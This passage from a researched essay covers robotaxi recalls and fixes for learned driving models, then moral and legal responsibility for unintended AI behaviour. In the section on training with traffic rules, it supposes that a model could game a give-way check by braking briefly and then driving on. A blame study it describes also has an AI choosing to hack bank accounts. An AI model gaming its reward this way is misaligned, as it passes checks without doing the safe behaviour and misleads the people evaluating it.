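Companies often combine these methods. They seldom specify in their filings whether a "software update" is a new rule or a retrained network, so outsiders have to judge a correction mostly by how the cars behave afterwards.

### The flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April.

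The car had detected the water, so the fault lay in how it responded. Waymo describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop on faster roads when a lane may be impassable. Designers may have chosen this behaviour because a car that stops in a fast lane risks being hit from behind and most water on roads is shallow. Alternatively, the system may have learned it from drivers who slow down for puddles. Waymo has not published which explanation is correct.

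On the day of the incident, Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain of all 3,791 affected vehicles, using weather-based controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April, when the final remedy was still in development.

A month later, two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and Waymo suspended service in several southern cities. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* counts six cities and reports that the company had expected to correct the software without interrupting service. SFist (2026) named four of them: Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas.

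The limits may have failed in Atlanta because it is hard to predict where water will collect. A forecast covers a whole district, but one blocked drain can flood a single street. The limits also applied only to faster roads, so they may not have covered the streets that flooded.

The problem returned in San Francisco on 18 November, when downtown had its wettest 18 November since 1918. The mayor said that at least five Waymo cars were stranded, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stood at a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff moved it to the right-hand lane. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not pause the service until about 11 a.m., when cars were already blocking traffic. It acted earlier the next week, suspending service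 at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of the forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

In April a car drove into deep water, and in November cars stopped and blocked the street. Stopping is usually safer for the passengers, but it can hold up ambulances. Waymo may have replaced one problem with another by making its cars more cautious about water, but nobody has established a link, and the cars may always have behaved this way on slow city streets. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) concludes only that the problem may be more complicated than it appears. As of early December 2026, no amended filing with a final remedy for the flood recall appears to be public, and Waymo still pauses service when storms are due.

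Pausing the service prevents further mistakes by the software, but some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. In Waymo's own comparison, human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars. A long pause could therefore cause more injuries than it prevents, although the comparison covers all kinds of weather and may not hold during a flood.

### The construction-zone recalls

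Waymo's June recall covered 3,871 vehicles and listed 13 incidents, six in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a ride that passenger Elliot Slade took in May. Slade said the car sped up in a construction zone despite signs and lights, and that police chased it. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

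In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributed the behaviour to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, to not recognising the construction zone, or to both. These faults need different corrections. A car that swerves between cones to keep away from a lorry may have recognised the closure but given it too little weight, which better recognition would not fix. A car that drives past a closure sign at full speed may not have recognised the closure at all, and changing its priorities would not help.

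According to the amended filing that NHTSA published in July, Waymo's software update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and to let remote assistants help more if a car entered one. It installed the update between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

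This was one of several corrections that year, and most of them did not hold:

| Correction | What happened next |
|---|---|
| April: limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved the response to closures | Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May |
| May: freeway driving suspended | Waymo resumed it from 25 June |
| June: software update and new operating procedures | Cars entered closed lanes again from 1 October |
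| 6 November: changes to reduce how often cars met freeway closures | Three cars drove through a coned-off area on 9 November |
| November: driverless freeway driving stopped, first in California and then everywhere | The stop was still in place when Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November |

Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) puts the total since 1 October at 11 vehicles and reports no collisions or injuries on 9 November. The new recall covers about 4,500 robotaxis.

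The June remedy did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. The 13 incidents in the June filing happened within 38 days, and the 11 later ones within at most seven weeks. These similar counts do not show that the update had no effect, because the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving during part of the earlier period, and it has not published how many closures its cars met in either period. The cause may also have changed. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo attributes the later incidents to "unusual circumstances" and is still working on a remedy.

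The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November because incidents had continued "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", as quoted in WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). It has this power because it issues the cars' operating permits. The DMV is also asking for more evidence than a recall requires. Under a recall, a company can install its remedy and resume driving, and NHTSA may investigate later. Before Waymo's cars return to freeways, the DMV wants the company to show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

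The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo's June update had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but the filing describes this improvement only for cars that detect they may be in a construction zone. The improvement may not have applied if the car on Interstate 280 had detected no such zone.

Waymo's other November recall concerned a very specific fault. A car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer, and there was a collision. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

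### Putting rules over a learned model

Engineers can block certain commands from a driving model without retraining it. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues added a rule-based guard to a recent version of TransFuser. The network proposes a command that sets the steering and the throttle or brake. The guard checks the command against five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. If the command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the closest command that breaks none.

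Several of the rules use the highest speed from which the car can still stop in the available distance. With a braking rate a and a distance d, this is:

v = √(2ad)

Suppose a car can brake at 4 metres per second squared and has 20 metres to stop before a red light, after subtracting a safety margin. Its highest safe speed is 12.6 metres per second, or about 46 kilometres per hour. The guard would brake a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour but not one travelling at 30.

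The researchers tested the guard on Fail2Drive, which has 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but in one of them the appearance or arrangement of the objects differs from anything in training.

| Result | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Success rate, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
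| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard cut collisions but made the car slower, and it ran out of time on 5 to 8 more routes in every 100. The driving score, which combines progress with penalties, hardly changed in unfamiliar scenes (79.5 without the guard and 80.0 with it) but fell from 90.2 to 86.7 in familiar ones. The scores without the guard come from a public leaderboard, not from the researchers' own runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

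Part of the benefit comes from the guard's radar check, which treats any solid object on the planned path as an obstacle, even if the network cannot classify it. In one scene, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated towards it, and the guard intervened. But the guard cannot plan a new path. When the network steered into the oncoming lane, the only safe command left was to stop, and the car stayed there until time ran out.

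A rule that made the car stop could have helped in San Antonio, because the car had already detected the water. A rule about closures could also help a car that recognises a closed lane but gives it too little weight. It wouldn't help a car that doesn't recognise the closure, because the rule would never apply.

### Training a model on traffic rules

A guard does not change the model itself, so the model keeps producing the same unsafe commands. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, tried to change the model. They first trained it on about 20,000 images to imitate a rule-based driver in CARLA. They then used reinforcement learning with three rules from the British Highway Code, on safe speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

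For each scene, the model proposed four actions. A program calculated where each action would take the car a moment later. It added 1 point for every rule the action followed and subtracted 1 for every rule it broke, ignoring rules that did not apply. The model also lost points for departing from what the rule-based driver had done.

On about 3,600 test images, the share of violations fell from 7.07% after imitation alone to 2.41% with the best of three training methods. The improvement varied widely between rules. After imitation, the model never slowed down when it should have given way, but after reinforcement learning it always did. The share of icy-road cases in which it kept to a safe speed rose from only 43.6% to 100%. The researchers attribute the low initial figure to demonstrations that broke the rule. Following distance improved only slightly, with violations falling from about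 12.5% to 10% of the cases where the rule applied.

The best method also made the model more hesitant than the other two. When driving straight, it braked 38.7% of the time, compared with about 30% for the others, and accelerated 4% of the time instead of about 10%. Nobody knows how this would affect a whole journey, because the model only predicted actions for recorded scenes and never drove. Its reward also did not include reaching the destination or giving a smooth ride.

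The result may also reflect a reward loophole. The researchers measured violations with the same rule checks they had used in training, and the check for giving way only requires the car to start slowing down. A model could satisfy this check by braking briefly whenever it detects a pedestrian at a crossing, and then driving on.

When the researchers left a rule out of the reward, they found that each rule mainly produced the behaviour it describes. Training on rules is therefore unlikely to correct a fault that nobody has written a rule for.

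### How a fix can create a new fault

A change meant for one situation usually affects others. Waymo's June update made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. If the software wrongly detected such a zone once every 10,000 freeway miles, cars in a fleet that drives 500,000 freeway miles a week would slow down unnecessarily 50 times a week, with fast traffic behind them. The update also gave construction zones more priority over other hazards. If engineers raised this priority too far, a car might stay out of a closed lane and hit a stopped vehicle it could have avoided by crossing the cones.

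Engineers use regression tests to check whether a correction has caused new failures. They run the old and new software through a library of recorded and simulated scenes and look for scenes that only the old software handled correctly. For example, an update might correct 60 failures in a library of 10,000 scenes and cause 20 new ones. That is 40 fewer failures overall, but one of the new ones may involve a school bus, so engineers have to examine each of them.

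When researchers added the guard to TransFuser, for example, the model's success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8% on Bench2Drive, whose scenes it had already handled well. Testing the guard only on unfamiliar hazards would not have revealed this loss.

Regression tests are good at catching recurring faults, and side effects in scenes engineers already know. They miss interactions that no scene in the test library triggers. Waymo's August 2025 release presumably passed the company's tests even though it made cars drive past school buses.

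A correction can also work in the recorded incident and fail in a slightly different one. On Fail2Drive, TransFuser's combined score was 18% lower when the same hazards looked unfamiliar. After the May incidents, engineers could have varied the spacing of the cones, the lighting and the position of the work vehicles, and held back some of these variations to test the finished update. If the new software failed on those, they would have known it had learned the examples rather than the general rule.

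### Monitoring after a correction

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they must report a crash within five days if, for example, someone dies or goes to hospital, the car hits a pedestrian or an airbag inflates. Companies report less serious crashes monthly, and only if the crashes probably caused more than $1,000 of damage.

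The order applies to crashes, so it does not require companies to report a car that passes a school bus or drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. Regulators may learn of such incidents from the company, the police or the public. Austin publishes an online dashboard of autonomous vehicle incidents. By mid-May 2026, it listed 31 for the year, including two failures to stop for a school bus. Dallas residents had nothing similar, according to the Dallas Observer.

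New rules in California let the police cite the company that owns a driverless car for a traffic violation, which creates a record even without a crash. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* adds that companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also order a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes. Such an order in effect temporarily shrinks the operational design domain by a small amount, which could help when a street floods faster than a company can respond to the forecast.

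The crash reports and the citations do not show how often the cars handled a hazard correctly, so regulators cannot use them to determine whether a correction lowered the failure rate.

The UN regulation on automated driving, which is not yet in force, would require manufacturers to monitor their systems in use and report safety problems to the authorities, including some that did not cause a crash. It would not bind the United States, which is not a party to the agreement it falls under.

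## Who is morally responsible for behaviour that nobody intended?

A company can correct a behaviour without settling who, if anyone, deserves blame for it. Waymo removed the school bus fault of August 2025 from its fleet within three months. But the parents of a child who had just crossed in front of one of its cars might still want someone to answer for what happened, even if nobody intended it.

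Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for something only if they had enough control over it, knew the relevant facts, and chose freely between real alternatives. A driver who deliberately runs a red light on a clear day meets all three conditions, but one whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail has lost control of the car and had no way of knowing that this would happen.

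Unintended behaviour seldom affects the condition of free choice, since nobody forces a company to release its software, but it makes the conditions of control and knowledge harder to meet. Waymo's engineers apparently did not know that their new predictions would trigger an older rule, and none of them was steering the car in Atlanta. Burton and colleagues describe a responsibility gap as the difference between helping to cause an outcome and having the kind of control that makes a person morally accountable for it.

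### Matthias's argument

The term became known through *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). One of its examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay.

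With an ordinary machine, according to Matthias, the operating manual divides responsibility. It specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who uses it as described has control and answers for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers. Learning machines upset this arrangement, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
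2. Some machines learn, often while in use, so nobody can predict what they will do in a particular case.
3. Manufacturers, programmers and operators therefore lack enough control over some of what these machines do.
4. Nobody else has that control either.
5. For some harms, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias adds that society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it has to deal with the gap.

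The claim about learning in use fits the lift better than it fits a robotaxi. As far as the recall filings show, Waymo's and Avride's cars changed their behaviour when the company installed new software, not because each car kept learning in traffic. Somebody approved each release and can be judged morally for that decision. However, Matthias also points out that people can only infer what a neural network has learned by testing it, and this is just as true of a network that no longer changes.

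The demand for prediction is the weakest part of the argument. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, because it does not guarantee that a particular lift will work. But drunk drivers cannot predict whom they will hit, and most get home without hitting anyone. We still blame those who do hit someone, because they knew they were taking a serious risk. If responsibility required predicting the particular event, they would have an excuse.

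A company can also control a system it cannot fully predict. Waymo restricted its whole fleet the same day one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio. It may not have been able to foresee that incident, but it had a good deal of control over whether another would happen.

In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point. Many of the replies start from that point. Matthias's proposals have also changed. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) suggested that "quasi-responsibility", a concept borrowed from another author, might be a way to handle the gap. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias argued that closing the gap means tackling large companies such as Google and Apple.

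### Answering for the risk

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that a manager can fairly be blamed for putting a car on public roads while knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. They apply the same reasoning to the head of a road safety agency that allows the car. They are less sure about the engineers who build it, because engineers have less power over the decision to release it.

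This reply is strongest when the danger is easy to imagine in advance. Cruise's designers could not have known that a particular woman would end up under one of their cars in San Francisco, but they could have asked whether someone might be trapped under a car after a collision, and designed the car to wait. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, argues that the harm was foreseeable and that Waymo and Mobileye had documented a more prudent design, in which the car stops after a collision instead of driving on. If those designs are older than the crash, they are good evidence that Cruise could have thought of this. The paper also cites the recall of 950 Cruise vehicles over the manoeuvre, but this is weaker evidence because it came after the crash, and many dangers look obvious in hindsight.

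The reply is much weaker when a company knows only that its software is imperfect. Every release probably contains some unknown fault, including releases that prevent many more injuries than they cause. If knowing this were enough to make a company blameworthy, releasing any driving software would be wrong, however safe it was.

### Intending a harm and foreseeing it

Many philosophers think it is worse to intend a harm than to foresee it as a side effect. The usual example compares two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to terrify the enemy, while the other bombs a weapons factory knowing it will kill people living nearby. According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, only the second bombing can be permissible, and only if the good it does is important enough to justify the deaths. Critics reply that the victims suffer the same harm whatever the pilot intended.

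One test of whether a company intends a harm or only foresees it is whether its plan would still work if the harm did not happen. For about two weeks in autumn 2025, Waymo kept its cars running while it tested and installed the school bus correction. It foresaw further violations but did not intend them, because its plan would have worked even better if no car had passed a bus in that time. Suppose instead that a company designs its cars to edge into the next lane so that other drivers brake out of fear. The company intends that fear because its plan depends on it, even if it hopes there will never be a crash.

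Designers can intend a behaviour without intending the harm it causes. Tesla deliberately made its cars roll through stop signs, but the feature did not depend on anyone getting hurt. If a car had hit a pedestrian while doing so, Tesla would have intended the rolling stop and, at most, foreseen the injury.

A company that foresees a harm is not excused because it did not intend it. The company still needs a good enough reason for accepting the risk, and it should take reasonable steps to reduce it. Austin's school district suggested one such step when it asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running. Waymo could reply that human drivers would have replaced its cars, but to support that reply it would need crash figures for those hours and streets, particularly for children near buses.

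### Knowing that unknown faults remain

Suppose a developer has tested a release for three million miles without seeing a certain type of failure. By the rule of three, the failure could still happen about once in a million miles, or twice a week in a fleet that drives two million miles a week. A developer who understands this and releases the software has accepted a risk, although nobody at the company knows whether there is a fault or what it would look like.

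If a company accepts the risk that its vehicles will sometimes behave in ways it did not intend, showing that a particular behaviour was unintended is not enough to show that the company is blameless. It also has to defend its decision to accept the risk.

Such a case moves closer to the tolerated class as the developer's knowledge becomes more specific. Engineers can do little with the knowledge that some faults probably remain, since that is true of nearly all software. If they know that faults probably remain in how their cars respond to school buses, they have a better idea of what to test and when to keep the cars off the road. By late December 2025, Waymo had good reason to believe its cars probably still had such faults, because the passes had continued after its update.

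A developer might also lack knowledge because it avoided finding out. If a company skips a test because it fears the result, it does not know about the fault, but it had control over whether it found out. Most people would consider its ignorance a poor excuse. The company is to blame because it decided not to test.

### When everyone was careful

When a bridge collapses even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, society accepts that nobody is to blame. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that society can treat intelligent machines the same way. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise their view, society must reduce the total risk from a technology and minimise the risk to each person. If it has done both, and failures are as rare as is technically feasible, it is morally acceptable that some accidents will be nobody's fault.

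This argument is convincing for accidents that happen despite real care. Its condition about each person makes it more demanding than it may sound. A fleet that injured far fewer people overall could still fail that condition if it put wheelchair users at greater risk than human drivers would.

Its weak point is the word "reasonable". Engineers know from long experience what careful bridge-building involves, but people still disagree about how much testing a new driving model needs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the comparison with bridges assumes the disputed standard of care. They also worry that experts would set the standard themselves and then honestly conclude that they had met it.

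Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, looks for responsibility in the decision to hand a task to a machine. In one example, a woman is riding in her self-driving car when a child runs into the road. Stripes of sunlight and shadow delay the car's detection of the child. The car asks her to take over, but she has too little time, and the car injures the child. Arguably, nobody was negligent in failing to foresee this.

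Porter separates two questions that are often conflated: whose action the harm counts as, and who deserves blame for it. Porter attributes the harm to everyone who took part in delegating the driving, including those who designed and approved the system and the person who used it. It therefore makes sense to judge them morally for the harm, even if they had no control or knowledge at the moment of the crash. Porter would blame them if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if the purpose of using the system did not justify imposing that risk on others.

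This account works best in cases where nobody could have predicted the behaviour, which is also where Matthias's argument seems strongest. A company cannot avoid moral judgement by pointing out that it did not foresee what its network would do, because it chose to let the network drive. The account is less helpful for deciding whether a particular purpose justifies a particular risk, which is often what people disagree about. It is also unclear who counts as delegating the driving. Jacinta sent her own car out on the road, but someone who orders a robotaxi may only be buying a ride.

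### Many people, and several gaps

A company's staff may together have had enough knowledge and control to prevent a harm, even if no individual did. For example, each team behind the two features in Waymo's school bus fault might have understood only its own feature. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that it is older than AI and also occurs in bureaucracies and ordinary companies.

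Group decisions can make the problem worse. Suppose three managers will release an update only if it recognises school buses and waits long enough for them. Ana thinks it does both, Ben thinks it only recognises them, and Carla thinks it only waits long enough. If they vote on each requirement separately, both pass two to one and the update goes out, although Ben and Carla each think it should not.

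*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Braham and van Hees that a procedure for decisions of this kind can avoid both a responsibility gap and the fragmentation of responsibility only if a single person determines the decision. Responsibility is fragmented, roughly speaking, when different people answer for different parts of the outcome. The proof concerns a formal model, but a company could realistically face the same choice between giving one person the final say over a release and accepting that responsibility will be divided.

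Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want companies to organise responsibility before anything goes wrong. For each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use should understand what it can and cannot do, and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. This requirement is most useful before a release, because that person can refuse to approve it. It does little for people harmed before a company adopted it. It may also be impossible to meet if nobody understands a neural network well enough, and appointing someone without the necessary knowledge or authority would only make that person a scapegoat.

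Nyholm and Lang, writing about opaque AI in healthcare, suggest that the people involved could voluntarily take some responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. A robotaxi company could do the same by explaining itself to an injured person and making amends without first disputing whether it was at fault. But companies can decline to do this, and those with the most to answer for may be the least willing to take responsibility voluntarily.

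Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that there are four responsibility gaps, not one. The examples and remedies below apply their distinctions to driving.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone it is fair to blame | Two features combine in a way that neither team could have expected | People with enough knowledge and authority to stop a release |
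| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the behaviour and their own part in it | No engineer can explain why a car leaves cyclists so little room | Better records, and engineers who understand the system's limits |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A regulator approves a fleet using figures it cannot check | Disclosure rules and technical staff at the regulator |
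| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and act on it | A team measures journey times but never the distance to cyclists | Training, and rewards for finding problems |

Cruise's conduct after the San Francisco crash shows why the distinction is useful. Many of the company's staff knew about the dragging, so an unpredictable network did not cause the failure to disclose it, and perfectly explainable software would not have solved that problem. But closing the other three gaps would not necessarily close the one concerning blame. Even if everyone tried to prevent harm and explained their decisions honestly, there could still be a crash for which nobody deserved blame.

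Some philosophers want to change the vocabulary. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control. *Responsibility assignment won’t solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) questions whether "responsibility" is a good tool for analysing these cases at all. More precise terms would help to describe the school bus case, in which Waymo knew different things in September and December, but people would still have to decide whether the company should have paused its service.

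### The moral crumple zone

People sometimes blame the wrong person for a system's failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator who absorbs the blame protects the technology's reputation.

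One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning came back. American news coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes, though Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them.

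The nearest human does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Press reports blamed the machine. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to become moral crumple zones right after a well-publicised accident, and when they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

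The Uber crash in Tempe in 2018 partly fits this pattern. Within days, the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, the NTSB described how the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and noted that the Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Video also showed the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, looking down shortly before the impact. She can fairly be blamed for that, but it is not the whole explanation. Elish cites research showing that pilots generally become less aware of their situation as automation increases, and Uber had designed a test that relied on one person staying alert while the car did nearly all the driving.

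Avride's safety operators may have had too little warning to prevent a crash, so they would be a clearer example if anyone blamed them for the crashes in Dallas and Austin.

A remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. The assistant controlled that answer but not the car. The assistant's fair share of the blame depends on how clearly the flashing lights appeared on the screen, how much time there was to answer, and what training Waymo had provided. Waymo maintains that its system can reject advice, so by its own account the decision to drive on was not the assistant's alone. Even if the assistant was careless, "human error" would therefore be an incomplete explanation.

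### How people assign blame

Experiments can show whom people blame, but not whom they ought to blame. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked Americans about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the first study, each car had a main driver and a backup driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. The 786 participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

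When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants mostly blamed the backup. It made little difference whether this was a human (86.9) or a machine (83.9). The results changed when both drivers made a mistake, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the backup failing to intervene:

| Main driver and backup | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup |
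|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human and machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine and human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine and machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

In cars with one human and one machine, participants rated the machine's blame about 20 points lower than that of a human in the same role. A second study, with 779 participants, also found that people blamed the machine less when it shared the driving. In a third, 973 participants read about cars that had to hit either one person or five, and whether the driver was human made no significant difference. The main result therefore applies to clear mistakes and may not extend to moral dilemmas.

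*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments, each with between 50 and about 160 British and American participants. The experiments used a story about an AI system and stolen money, not driving. The table shows the average blame ratings for four versions of the story. The effect size is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of that difference, so a larger number means a bigger or more consistent gap.

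| Version of the story | Blame for human | Blame for AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 | 0.96 |
| A user asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | 0.48 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | 0.44 |
| The AI asks for money, and a human chooses to hack | 93.8 | 25.3 | 1.80 |

People blamed whoever chose the harmful method, but they blamed a human about 20 points more than an AI for the same choice. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference.

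In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. The first resembles a tolerated risk, and the second an avoidable lack of knowledge. Participants judged the developer similarly in both versions, which suggests that they did not accept ignorance as much of an excuse. But the user's instructions also differed between the versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but had little effect on the AI's.

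Describing a system differently can also change who gets the blame. When Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 49.7 to 28.2. A company might therefore affect how people judge a safety driver just by describing the car's software as one system or several, although nobody has tested this with cars.

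Other findings conflict. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies, from 2021 and 2025, in which people blamed autonomous vehicles more than humans. But in a farming scenario, people blamed a robot less than a human or a company that had made the same decision. All of these experiments used short invented stories, so it would be risky to predict the public's reaction to a real crash from any one of them.

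Some of these judgements may be justified. A person can understand why theft is wrong and decide against it, but it is doubtful that current AI systems can do so in the same sense. That would be a good reason to blame the human more for the same choice. The lower blame that Awad and colleagues found for machines that share the driving is harder to justify, because humans who shared it do not seem to have been blamed less. People driving alone in the second study scored 75.7, about the same as each of the two human drivers in the first. A machine scored 75.6 when driving alone, 59.5 with a human backup and 48.5 as the backup to a human.

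Participants in the second study also rated the passenger of a fully autonomous car 32.6 out of 100 when the car failed to avoid a pedestrian. The passenger had no part in the driving, so the usual condition of control does not support this rating. Porter's account might support it a little, if getting into the car counts as delegating the driving.

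## Who is legally liable, and does intent matter?

A court can order a company to compensate an injured person without finding that anyone deserved blame. What the company intended or knew matters a great deal for criminal punishment and for punitive damages, which are payments meant to punish. It matters less for ordinary compensation, and hardly at all when the police report a driverless car for a traffic violation.

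Suppose a robotaxi is waiting at the end of a side street while a man cycles past, towing his daughter Mia in a low trailer. In the recordings used to train the software, the road behind a passing bicycle was nearly always clear, so the car has learned to move off as soon as the bicycle has gone by. It drives into the trailer and breaks Mia's leg. Nobody at the company knew the car had learned to do this, and the company's two million test scenes with cyclists included no trailers.

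### Negligence

A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care, and harms them as a result. It can be negligent even if it never noticed the danger, because courts compare it with a reasonable developer in the same position. Only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable. Mia's lawyer would have to show that a reasonable developer would have realised that a car might overlook something towed behind a bicycle, but not that anyone could have predicted this shortcut.

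In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. It is negligent to leave out a precaution if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose testing with trailers would have cost $50,000 and exposed the fault. Without the tests, the fleet had a 20% chance of a crash causing $1 million of harm. P × L is then $200,000, which is more than B, so the company should have run the tests.

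Before the crash, however, the company had no reason to single out trailers. If its engineers could have listed a thousand equally plausible rare objects, testing them all at the same price would have cost $50 million. Mia's lawyer would reply that bicycle trailers are common and belong near the top of the list. Both sides would need expert witnesses, and the family could lose if the company had tested as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably expect.

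Phil Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed a way to avoid this argument, in which courts would hold the automated system to the standard of a careful human driver and hold the manufacturer liable when the system falls short. A person who drove into a clearly visible trailer would almost certainly be negligent, so if an automated system did the same, nobody would need to examine the company's testing. Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who collided with a Cruise car in San Francisco in 2017, sued General Motors on a similar basis, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. They settled in 2018, so the court never decided the question.

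### Strict product liability

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, according to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American law. The usual example is a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. It makes no difference whether the manufacturer could have foreseen or prevented the crack.

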